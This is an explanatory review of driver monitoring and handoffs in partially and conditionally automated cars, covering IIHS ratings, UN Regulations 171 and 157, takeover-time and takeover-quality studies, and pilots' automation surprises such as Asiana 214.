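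Escalated warnings fell, but the drivers' behaviour around the reminders gives no sign that they were watching the road more. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would still conclude that its drivers had become more attentive. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 72 escalations, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout.

The study had no comparison group that drove without reminders, so it can't show whether the reminders made people more attentive. IIHS's Volvo study doesn't settle this, because the researchers recruited the group with the updated reminders differently, enrolling only people who drove a lot on highways. A better test would randomly assign drivers to different kinds of monitoring and measure how they respond to a staged hazard. Horrey and Wickens's results give some reason to expect that warnings that cut long looks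 short would help, but their experiment did not test such warnings.

Monitoring can also wrongly flag drivers who are supervising properly. About half the warnings in the Tesla study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. In interviews with 103 users of Tesla's systems for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), a few said the automation had switched off while they were supervising it. Switching off abruptly is also a poor response to real inattention, because it returns control to a driver who may not be watching the road.

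### Rating the safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). It rated one of the 14 systems, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Testers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and in hands-free cars put a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands. No system passed all of these monitoring tests.

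IIHS also wanted the car to warn the driver in two forms, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Within 20 seconds, it had to add a third form of warning or begin an emergency slowdown. If the driver still did not respond, the car had to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system met all the emergency requirements.

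The Mach-E was among the cars IIHS rated poor, but its monitoring came close to passing and its reminders met every requirement. Its main weaknesses must therefore have been in other categories. For example, IIHS also marked systems down if drivers could use them with emergency braking switched off, which the NTSB found that BlueCruise allowed. The reminder requirements cover drivers who stay disengaged for many seconds, so a car can meet them and still not warn someone who keeps glancing up briefly, as the San Antonio driver did.

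### Requirements in Europe and the United States

Under the older European rules, a car with assisted steering only had to check that the driver was holding the wheel, and could wait 15 seconds before its first warning. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor both hands and eyes. If the driver ignores every warning, the car must stop itself safely. The regulation also bars carmakers from letting drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit. It applies in places including the European Union and Japan, but not in the United States.

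Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top scores. The table compares the two sets of gaze requirements.

| | UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | Euro NCAP (October 2025) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Condition for approving a Level 2 system | Voluntary, for top ratings | No federal standard |
| Warning after one long look away | Within 5 seconds | After 3 seconds | None required |
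| Repeated short looks away | Carmaker must have a strategy; no fixed limit | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 | None required |
| Look at the road that counts as re-engagement | At least 0.2 seconds, longer if the situation requires | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks | None required |

Before countries voted on Regulation 171, Mütze (2024) argued in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that five seconds was too long to let drivers look away. Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council, cited a study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He proposed a limit of 3.5 seconds, as in the EU's separate rule on distraction warnings at higher speeds, or preferably two.

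Even a two-second limit would not have triggered a warning in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, because none of the driver's looks at the touchscreen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. Euro NCAP's running total is better suited to that case, because his brief glances at the road would not have reset it. Euro NCAP's phone test is less suited to the Philadelphia case, because it covers phones held at the sides of the wheel, below the driver's view through the windshield, but the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers in her line of sight to the road.

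Regulators are still revising the UN rule. An April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) covers periods when the car does not ask for hands on the wheel and would strengthen monitoring of disengaged drivers.

In the United States, the NTSB asked NHTSA in March 2026 to require monitoring that adds up a driver's short glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It made a similar recommendation to Ford. NHTSA has been researching driver monitoring but had not set a performance standard by then. It also lacks a full count of the crashes such a standard might prevent, because it relies on reports from carmakers, who may not know about a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

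## How long drivers take to resume control

Drivers using Level 3 automation, unlike those using Level 2, are allowed to look away from the road, so safety depends partly on how quickly they can take over when the car alerts them to do so.

### From request to control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads something on a phone. It detects roadworks ahead that it can't handle and issues a takeover request. With invented times, the handoff might go like this:

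| Seconds after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car sounds a tone and shows a message |
| 0.8 | The driver looks up at the road |
| 1.9 | The driver has put down the phone and holds the wheel |
| 3 | The driver makes the first deliberate steering or braking input |
| 10 | The car reaches the roadworks |
| 15 | The driver's speed and steering are steady again |

The takeover time is 3 seconds and the time budget is 10 seconds, which leaves the driver 7 seconds to slow down or change lanes. "Reaction time" is a vaguer term because it could mean the time to the driver's first look (0.8 seconds), first touch of the wheel (1.9 seconds) or first deliberate input (3 seconds).

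In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button, and others until the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. Many who use the second definition count an action as deliberate once the steering wheel turns 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves 10% of its travel, because smaller movements may only steady the car. A driver can reach either threshold without having understood the situation, and may not have steady control until much later.

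### Five seconds or seven

The thresholds come from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), which tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over. During the drive, they did a visual task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console.

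After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed two crashed cars blocking the lane. At the same moment, the simulator sounded a tone and displayed an icon. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crashed cars and half were seven. The researchers excluded four people who had been paying extra attention to the road and analysed the other 28.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
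|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean takeover time (whichever came first) | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after taking over | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |

Drivers given two more seconds to take over used about 0.8 seconds of the extra time before acting and the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver was under pressure. Drivers given less time acted faster but generally drove worse after taking over. A comparison group who had been driving by hand responded in roughly half the time, although they heard no tone.

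### Drivers in no hurry

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph and repeatedly handed control to the automation and took it back. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and a car at that speed travels half a mile in the longest of those times. They took longer when they had been busy with another task.

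The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but might have resumed control much sooner in an emergency, so that figure doesn't measure how quickly people can respond. These drivers also had plenty of practice, since they received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. But after issuing a request, a car can't easily detect whether the driver is taking their time or is confused.

Eriksson and Stanton warned engineers not to base routine handoffs on experiments with emergencies. A driver who gets only seven seconds' notice of a motorway exit may swerve or brake sharply. Those reactions may be acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but in ordinary traffic they create a new danger.

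### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, people took 0.87 seconds to brake at the sight of a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, a display counted down from 60 seconds, and people took 19.8 seconds on average.

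The researchers estimated the effect of each factor in two ways. They averaged the differences found within individual studies, where little else had changed, and they fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model starts from an urgent Level 3 takeover that takes 2.15 seconds, in which the request includes a sound and the driver is looking at a screen but not holding it.

| Factor | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
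|---|---|---|
| Long rather than short time budget (in the model, low rather than high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Request with a sound, rather than visual only | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
| Request with vibration, rather than visual only (in the model, added to a sound) | −1.41 s* | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | No estimate |
| Visual task without a handheld device, rather than no task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
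| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no task | +1.19 s* | No estimate |

The asterisks mark estimates based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. They use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so carmakers shouldn't treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, instead of developing new kinds of warning that might save a fraction of a second.

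The two methods give different estimates of how much a handheld device slows takeover, but even the smaller estimate is a 25% increase. Moving the arms back to the wheel seems to take longer than noticing and understanding the request. The researchers therefore advise against allowing handheld devices where takeovers may be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen as safer. In Gold's experiment, doing the task on a tablet rather than in the console made no significant difference, but a study of 28 drivers could easily have missed a real one.

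Age had no consistent effect on how long drivers took to resume control. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other activities.

### What simulators miss

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them respond more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments probably make them faster.

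Practice shortens takeover times in experiments. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and the second takeover is typically about a second faster than the first. Drivers also respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go weeks without an unexpected request, so their takeover time would be closer to that of the first trial in an experiment than to the experiment's average.

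Experiments are also shorter than a long motorway journey. Gold's participants had been riding for about 14 minutes and had spent a third of that time on the visual task. Zhang and colleagues wanted to analyse the length of the automated drive and the driver's drowsiness, but too many studies did not report them.

The estimate for closed eyes probably understates the effect of real sleep. People who shut their eyes because a researcher asked them to are still waiting for a signal, whereas someone who has fallen asleep may not hear it or may wake up confused. Some participants in experiments never responded, so there was no takeover time to record. Researchers left them out of the averages, which makes the published figures too low for the group as a whole.

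Data from real cars don't show which of these biases is larger. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's studies. Real danger may have made these drivers faster, but they were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and they would have been faster than someone reading a phone anyway.

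### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected a much larger set of recordings, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Many of the drivers were volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these volunteers may not be typical drivers. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car, and left out those where the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

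The drivers in this study used Level 2 cars and mostly decided for themselves when to take control. The study therefore can't measure takeover time, which is counted from a request to take over. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is unsurprising because pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off.

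Considerable danger can remain after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou looked at time to collision in the recordings, defined as the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

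Braking takes time to build up and to slow the car, so a driver whose takeover time is just within the time budget may still crash.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for many others. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, most drivers respond within a few seconds but a small number take much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that this distribution fitted their 520 average takeover times better than an ordinary bell curve did, and Liang and colleagues report that individual drivers' times usually have a long tail of slow responses too.

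Let the median be 3 seconds and the spread of the logarithms, σ, be 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(t/3)/0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 7 seconds, ln(7/3)/0.5 is 1.69 and the share is about 4.5%. For 10 seconds it is about 0.8%. The mean takeover time is only 3.4 seconds, but out of 1,000 drivers, 45 would miss a seven-second deadline and 8 would miss a ten-second one. A car at 130 km/h covers 253 metres in 7 seconds and 361 metres in 10.

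A lower average doesn't guarantee fewer late drivers. A new warning might, for example, cut the median to 2.5 seconds but confuse some drivers, raising σ to 0.7. The mean would fall to 3.2 seconds, but about 24 drivers in 1,000 would take longer than ten seconds, three times as many as before. If researchers reported only the mean, the new warning would look like an improvement.

These parameters are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. A σ of 0.5 implies a standard deviation of just over half the mean. This is near the wide end of the groups that Liang and colleagues list, where the standard deviation ranged from about a quarter of the mean to a little over half. If σ were 0.35, only about 0.8% of drivers would take more than seven seconds.

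The lognormal curve also assumes that everyone responds eventually. With the original parameters, fewer than one driver in 10,000 would respond too late if the budget were extended to 20 seconds. But if one driver in 200 is asleep and doesn't wake up, one request in 200 will go unanswered however long the car waits.

### Choosing a time budget

The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. For ten of these studies, the reviewers subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, with 6.00 seconds of the budget left.

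This average depends partly on which time budgets the researchers tested. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. A study that finds seven seconds better than four doesn't show that seven is enough.

A very early request can also fail, because drivers who see no reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to use signs such as where the driver is looking and how heavy the traffic is to predict how long the driver will need, and then add a margin. But the car can give the driver more time only if it detects the problem early enough. A motorway exit may be predictable several minutes ahead, but a load that has just fallen off a truck is not.

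### When nobody takes over

International rules for Level 3 driving require a plan for when the driver doesn't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one for planned events, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must also switch off whatever the driver is watching or reading on the car's own screens. This does not interrupt a driver who is holding a phone, although handheld devices are among the things that most delay drivers in resuming control.

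If the driver doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It slows down and may stop on the hard shoulder, beside the road, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, but should do so only when that reduces the risk. It must normally wait at least three seconds into the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. A severe fault in the system or the vehicle can also trigger the manoeuvre.

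Under these rules, a slow response should be much less dangerous than in Gold's experiment, where the drivers had to avoid the crashed cars themselves. The automation must keep driving while it waits for the driver, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. From 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), braking at a firm 5 m/s² takes

v²/(2a) = 36.1²/(2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres

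Suppose the car first detects a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead, which at this speed is 5.5 seconds away. That is too late to give the driver ten seconds' notice, but the car still has enough room to stop by itself. It can be easier to build a car that brakes for an obstacle than one that warns the driver early enough to take over.

The United Nations text requires the car to avoid a collision with a crossing pedestrian only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and states that a system might not prevent every collision in situations beyond those it describes. A car that stops in a traffic lane also becomes a hazard, like the stationary cars in the two BlueCruise crashes.

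### Mercedes pauses Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car stopped itself. It was the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It went on sale in the United States in 2023 in the S-Class and the electric EQS, and worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada.

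In January 2026 Mercedes paused the programme and left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. A company spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said that the system didn't offer customers enough benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Jacobs also cites the cost and the loss of Luminar, which supplied the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which later declared bankruptcy. WardsAuto adds that Mercedes had trouble getting Level 3 approved state by state. None of these reasons concerns drivers taking over too slowly.

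The pause left American buyers without a new Level 3 car, at least until General Motors launches its planned 2028 model. In the new S-Class, Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system that works in cities as well as on highways, but the driver has to supervise it.

Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, about the maximum Regulation 157 allows. If it also gives drivers ten seconds, the car will travel about 360 metres in that time, compared with 180 at Drive Pilot's top speed. WardsAuto reports that the main addition to the current hardware will be backup steering, braking and power systems, which would let the car stop safely if a primary system failed and the driver didn't respond.

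## How well drivers perform after taking over

Drivers in Gold's study took control within two or three seconds on average, but those with the shorter time budget generally drove worse afterwards. Researchers therefore measure takeover time separately from takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly a person drives after taking over. A driver might grab the wheel quickly but swerve into an occupied lane.

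### Measuring quality

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but no accepted standard for choosing among them. The table lists some of the main indicators.

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The closest the car came to a collision, in seconds | A driver can keep it long by braking dangerously hard |
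| Peak braking | The strongest deceleration | Hard braking may be the right response to a late request |
| Peak lateral acceleration | The strongest sideways acceleration | A gentle drift into an occupied lane scores well |
| Lane deviation | The average or greatest distance from the lane's centre | It means little if the driver has to change lanes |
| Mirror checks | Whether and when the driver looks in the mirrors | A driver can look without taking anything in |
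| Collisions | How many drivers hit something | They are rare unless the test is unusually hard |

If a car is 60 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 20 m/s, the time to collision is 60/20 = 3 seconds. A driver who starts braking after one second has 40 metres left in which to lose those 20 m/s, which requires

v²/(2d) = 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s²

A driver who starts braking after one second must slow at 5 m/s², which is firm braking. If the driver waits another second, only 20 metres are left and the required braking doubles to 10 m/s², about the limit of what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

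The same takeover can be rated good or bad depending on the measure used. According to Liang and colleagues' review, Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover in 2016, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected in 2018 that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and unnatural.

### Hands before understanding

In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) staged an emergency that they did not expect every driver to handle. Volunteers in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler wrote texts and searched the internet on the central screen while the car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved and revealed a broken-down vehicle. Cars filled the left lane, so the driver had to brake. The car issued a takeover request and began braking gently, which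 left 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision if the driver did nothing.

The researchers divided the 89 drivers into three groups according to how they had looked at the road in the minute before the request. The longest look away averaged 44 seconds for the 20 drivers who looked up least and 9 seconds for the 33 who looked up most. All three groups touched the steering wheel about equally soon, after 1.14 seconds on average. But the drivers who had looked up least started braking later than those who had looked up most (after 2.31 seconds, compared with 1.63) and crashed more often (45%, compared with 15%). All but two of the drivers who crashed hit cars in the left lane, so they apparently steered before they understood that the lane was full.

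Zeeb and colleagues suggest this happens because two processes run in parallel. On hearing the request, the driver looks at the road and takes the wheel almost by reflex, while separately working out what is happening and what to do. Inattention slows only the second process. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* describes a similar result from 2009, when Merat and Jamson found that drivers responded immediately to a handover signal but braked less effectively than when they had been driving manually.

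The 2015 experiment probably exaggerates the effect of understanding. Twenty-seven drivers were already looking at the road when the request came, and the comparison of braking times seems to include them. Drivers also chose how often to look up, so those who looked up more often may have been more careful in general.

In 2016 Zeeb and colleagues avoided self-selection by assigning tasks at random. Of 79 drivers, 68 wrote an email, read a news article or watched a video on a fixed touchscreen, and 11 had no task. In the main test, the lane markings faded on a bend and the automation switched off after four seconds unless the driver took over sooner. A crosswind then pushed the car sideways for ten seconds.

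The groups again did not differ detectably in how soon they touched the wheel. Drivers without a task averaged 20 cm from the centre of the lane, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading and 29 cm for those who had been watching a video. Nobody crashed. The extra eight or nine centimetres matter little in a lane more than three metres wide, although the same lapse might matter more in an emergency. Drivers rated email the most distracting task and the video the least, but those who wrote emails did no worse on any measure than drivers without a task. How distracted drivers feel may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will take over.

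In a third experiment, from 2017, holding a tablet slowed the reflex. Zeeb and colleagues had drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet that was either mounted in the car or held in their hands. When a gust of wind required them to steer, drivers with no task touched the wheel after 1.17 seconds, those with a mounted tablet after 1.48 seconds and those holding one after 2.19 seconds. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. About a third of the drivers holding a tablet put it away before doing anything else. They touched the wheel after three seconds, and their greatest distance from the centre of the lane averaged 1.83 metres, which would put roughly half the car over the lane marking.

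In a separate test that required braking, a harder reading task did not significantly affect how soon or how well drivers responded. The researchers suggest that drivers absorbed in a task brake spontaneously to gain time. Braking helps when a car cuts in ahead, but it doesn't correct a drift out of the lane.

### The first minute at the wheel

Drivers may still be unsteady after the first few seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator on a 70 mph motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

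Drivers' gaze also took time to settle after the handoffs triggered by looking away. The share of time they spent looking at the centre of the road rose sharply between 15 and 20 seconds after the handoff, then fell until about 40 to 45 seconds. That share stayed fairly constant after the regular handoffs, and from about ten seconds onwards drivers also steered more steadily than after the handoffs triggered by looking away.

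Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. Expectation may not fully explain the difference, because the irregular handoffs always came when the driver was looking away. Averaged over the whole period of manual driving, only speed differed significantly between the two kinds of handoff. The experiment had no fully manual drive for comparison, so it shows when drivers settled down but not whether they then drove as well as someone who had never used the automation.

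These results matter for crash investigations. If a driver crashes 20 seconds after taking over, the car's data will show manual control, but the handoff may still have contributed.

### Situation awareness or spare capacity?

Situation awareness is how well a person perceives what is around them, understands it and anticipates what will happen next. Several experiments suggest that drivers with better situation awareness are more successful at taking over safely. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them, by van den Beukel and van der Voort (2013) and by Tan and Zhang (2022).

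Agrawal and Peeta (2021), by contrast, found that awareness before a takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse. Jia, Huang and Du (2024) also found that greater awareness did not necessarily improve quality. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that mental load was a critical predictor of safety. But more load is not always harmful. In a 2012 experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, drivers who used a phone during automated driving braked sooner in an emergency than drivers who had nothing to do.

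Liang, Kästle and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times in a simulator, with no, light or moderate traffic and an easy, medium or hard memory task. Each time, they had seven seconds to change lanes before reaching a crash ahead. The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure situation awareness and spare capacity, which is a driver's capability minus the demands of the task.

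They then trained a machine-learning model to predict ten measures of performance from each driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the typical prediction error fell when they added awareness or spare capacity to the model. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

| Measure | Awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
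| Time to press the takeover button | 9%* | 3% |
| Time to look at the road | 10%* | 1% |
| Takeover time | 6%* | 12%* |
| Sharpest steering | 3% | 10%* |
| Peak acceleration | 1% | 14%* |
| Peak braking | 3% | 13%* |
| Minimum time to collision | −1% | 3% |
| Driver's sense of having enough time | 0% | 4% |
| Driver's sense of risk | 13%* | 26%* |
| Driver's satisfaction | 16%* | 37%* |

Awareness helped predict how soon drivers made their first, nearly automatic responses, and spare capacity helped predict how abruptly they then handled the car. Neither helped predict the minimum time to collision. This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, since researchers who measure peak braking could find that spare capacity matters, while those who measure time to collision could find that it doesn't.

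The evidence for spare capacity is weaker than the table suggests. Drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, so having just braked hard may have led them to report less capability. The researchers also treated frequent and long looks at the side mirrors as a sign of low spare capacity, but heavier traffic could make drivers both check their mirrors more and manoeuvre more sharply. The model's inputs did not include traffic density. Drivers who spent less time checking their mirrors also tended to be more satisfied with their performance, which is another reason to be wary of self-ratings.

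Support from earlier work is also mixed. Zeeb's 2015 experiment found that more aware drivers were no quicker to put their hands back on the wheel, although Liang, Kästle and colleagues cite it as evidence that they were.

### How evidence builds up to a response

An average takeover time doesn't explain why a driver acts at one moment and not another. Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists first developed for simple laboratory decisions, offer an explanation:

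1. The driver looks at the road and sees an obstacle.
2. As the car approaches, the obstacle's image grows in the driver's eye, an effect called looming.
3. The driver's brain adds up this evidence from moment to moment, with some random variation.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver brakes or steers.

An obstacle of width W at distance d takes up an angle of about W/d in the driver's view. If the car is closing at speed v, that angle grows at Wv/d². Dividing this rate by the angle gives v/d, which is 1 divided by the time to collision. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the image grows by a third of its size per second. The driver can therefore sense how urgent the situation is without knowing the distance, the speed or the size of the obstacle.

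In the simplest version, without random variation, the driver adds up v/d from the first look at the road. If the time to collision at that moment is T, the evidence after t seconds is ln(T/(T − t)). With a threshold of A, the driver responds after

t = T(1 − e^(−A))

For an illustrative threshold of 0.4, this is about a third of T. A driver who looks up three seconds before a collision brakes 1.0 seconds later, with 2.0 seconds left. A driver who looks up two seconds before the collision reacts faster, braking after 0.66 seconds, but is in more danger because they have 1.3 seconds left and must brake at about 7.5 m/s² instead of 5.

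The model also predicts that drivers respond later when they have more time. Gold's drivers did, using an average of 42% of the five-second budget and 41% of the seven-second one, but two averages are weak support for the model. The obstacle was initially about 170 or 230 metres away, where looming is very slow, so these drivers must also have relied on other evidence, such as the tone and the swerving car ahead.

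With random variation added, the model predicts the range of response times in a given situation and the share of drivers who will respond too late. Engineers could use it to estimate the risk at speeds and distances that nobody has tested, whereas an average from one experiment applies only to similar conditions. But they must first estimate the threshold and the variation from data. Looming also does not apply to hazards such as faded lane markings, and a supervisor who expects the car to brake by itself may discount the evidence and wait.

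### Improving the handoff

A staged request first tells the driver that a takeover is coming and only later asks for it. Two experiments offer some indirect support for this approach, though neither compared a staged request with a single one. Wandtner found in a simulator that drivers avoided other tasks before takeovers they could predict, which would leave more of them with free hands. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' experiment steered more steadily when handoffs were regular.

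Adding sound or vibration to a takeover request mainly makes drivers respond sooner, whereas a display that explains the situation could also improve their decisions. Zeeb's 2015 simulator showed only a red steering-wheel icon, which signaled drivers to take over but did not show that the left lane was full. A display of the surrounding traffic might have kept some of them from steering into that lane. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath reported in 2013 that drivers had longer times to collision when the car indicated that its automation was uncertain, which is evidence of a safer margin but not necessarily of a smoother takeover.

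Practice may improve the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Gold and Bengler (2014) found that drivers reacted faster and better the second time they had to take over. In the 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, response times fell most among drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, while regular users did not improve detectably.

Before the emergency in the 2015 experiment, every driver had completed two takeovers with a comfortable 12 seconds each. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that these easy takeovers led drivers to expect plenty of time and contributed to the crashes. If they are right, training should include some urgent takeovers, which drivers can practise safely only in a simulator or on a closed track.

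## Pilots who do not know what the automation is doing

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and usually at least two of them watch the instruments. They are much better prepared than drivers to take over, but they can still lose track of what the automation is doing. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the aircraft does something its crew did not expect.

An airliner's autopilot and its autothrottle, which sets engine power, each have several modes. One mode might hold a chosen rate of descent, while another might hold a chosen speed and let the rate of descent vary. The automation sometimes changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. A pilot who misses the change will think the automation is still in the earlier mode. Mistaking one mode for another is called mode confusion, and the pilot's next input may then have an unintended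 effect.

### Surprises on ordinary flights

In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft. About 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) reported similar ratings from Boeing 737-300 pilots, whom they also asked to describe their surprises. They sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied.

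Twenty-eight of the reports concerned modes that changed without a command. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that pushed the speed outside its target range. The automation then switched to a mode that protected the speed, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

Another 38 reports concerned how the automation calculates and flies a programmed climb or descent. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000 and they did not update the flight computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

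Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. The pilots soon mastered the standard tasks, but in the last sessions many still had gaps in their understanding. A pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff and climb, yet have trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods partly blamed the displays, because pilots had to piece together the automation's current targets from several places in the cockpit.

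Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, so its results are a poor guide to how common surprises are. But crews in the simulator sessions, who had not volunteered reports of surprises, had the same kinds of difficulty.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in clear daylight. Three of the 307 people on board died. In *Mismanaged Descent*, Lacagnina (2014) recounts the approach, drawing on the NTSB's report. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was training on the 777 and had flown it for 33.5 hours in airline service. The instructor monitoring him was on his first flight in that role. A third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

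The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves. About five nautical miles from the runway, they were 450 feet too high. The trainee set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. He then selected a mode called flight level change, believing it would bring the aircraft down faster. But this mode takes the aircraft towards the selected altitude, and the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the automation raised the nose and added power to climb.

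The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the power back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the thrust levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, so it left the power where he had set it and no longer controlled speed. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the trainee had not announced the mode he had selected, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

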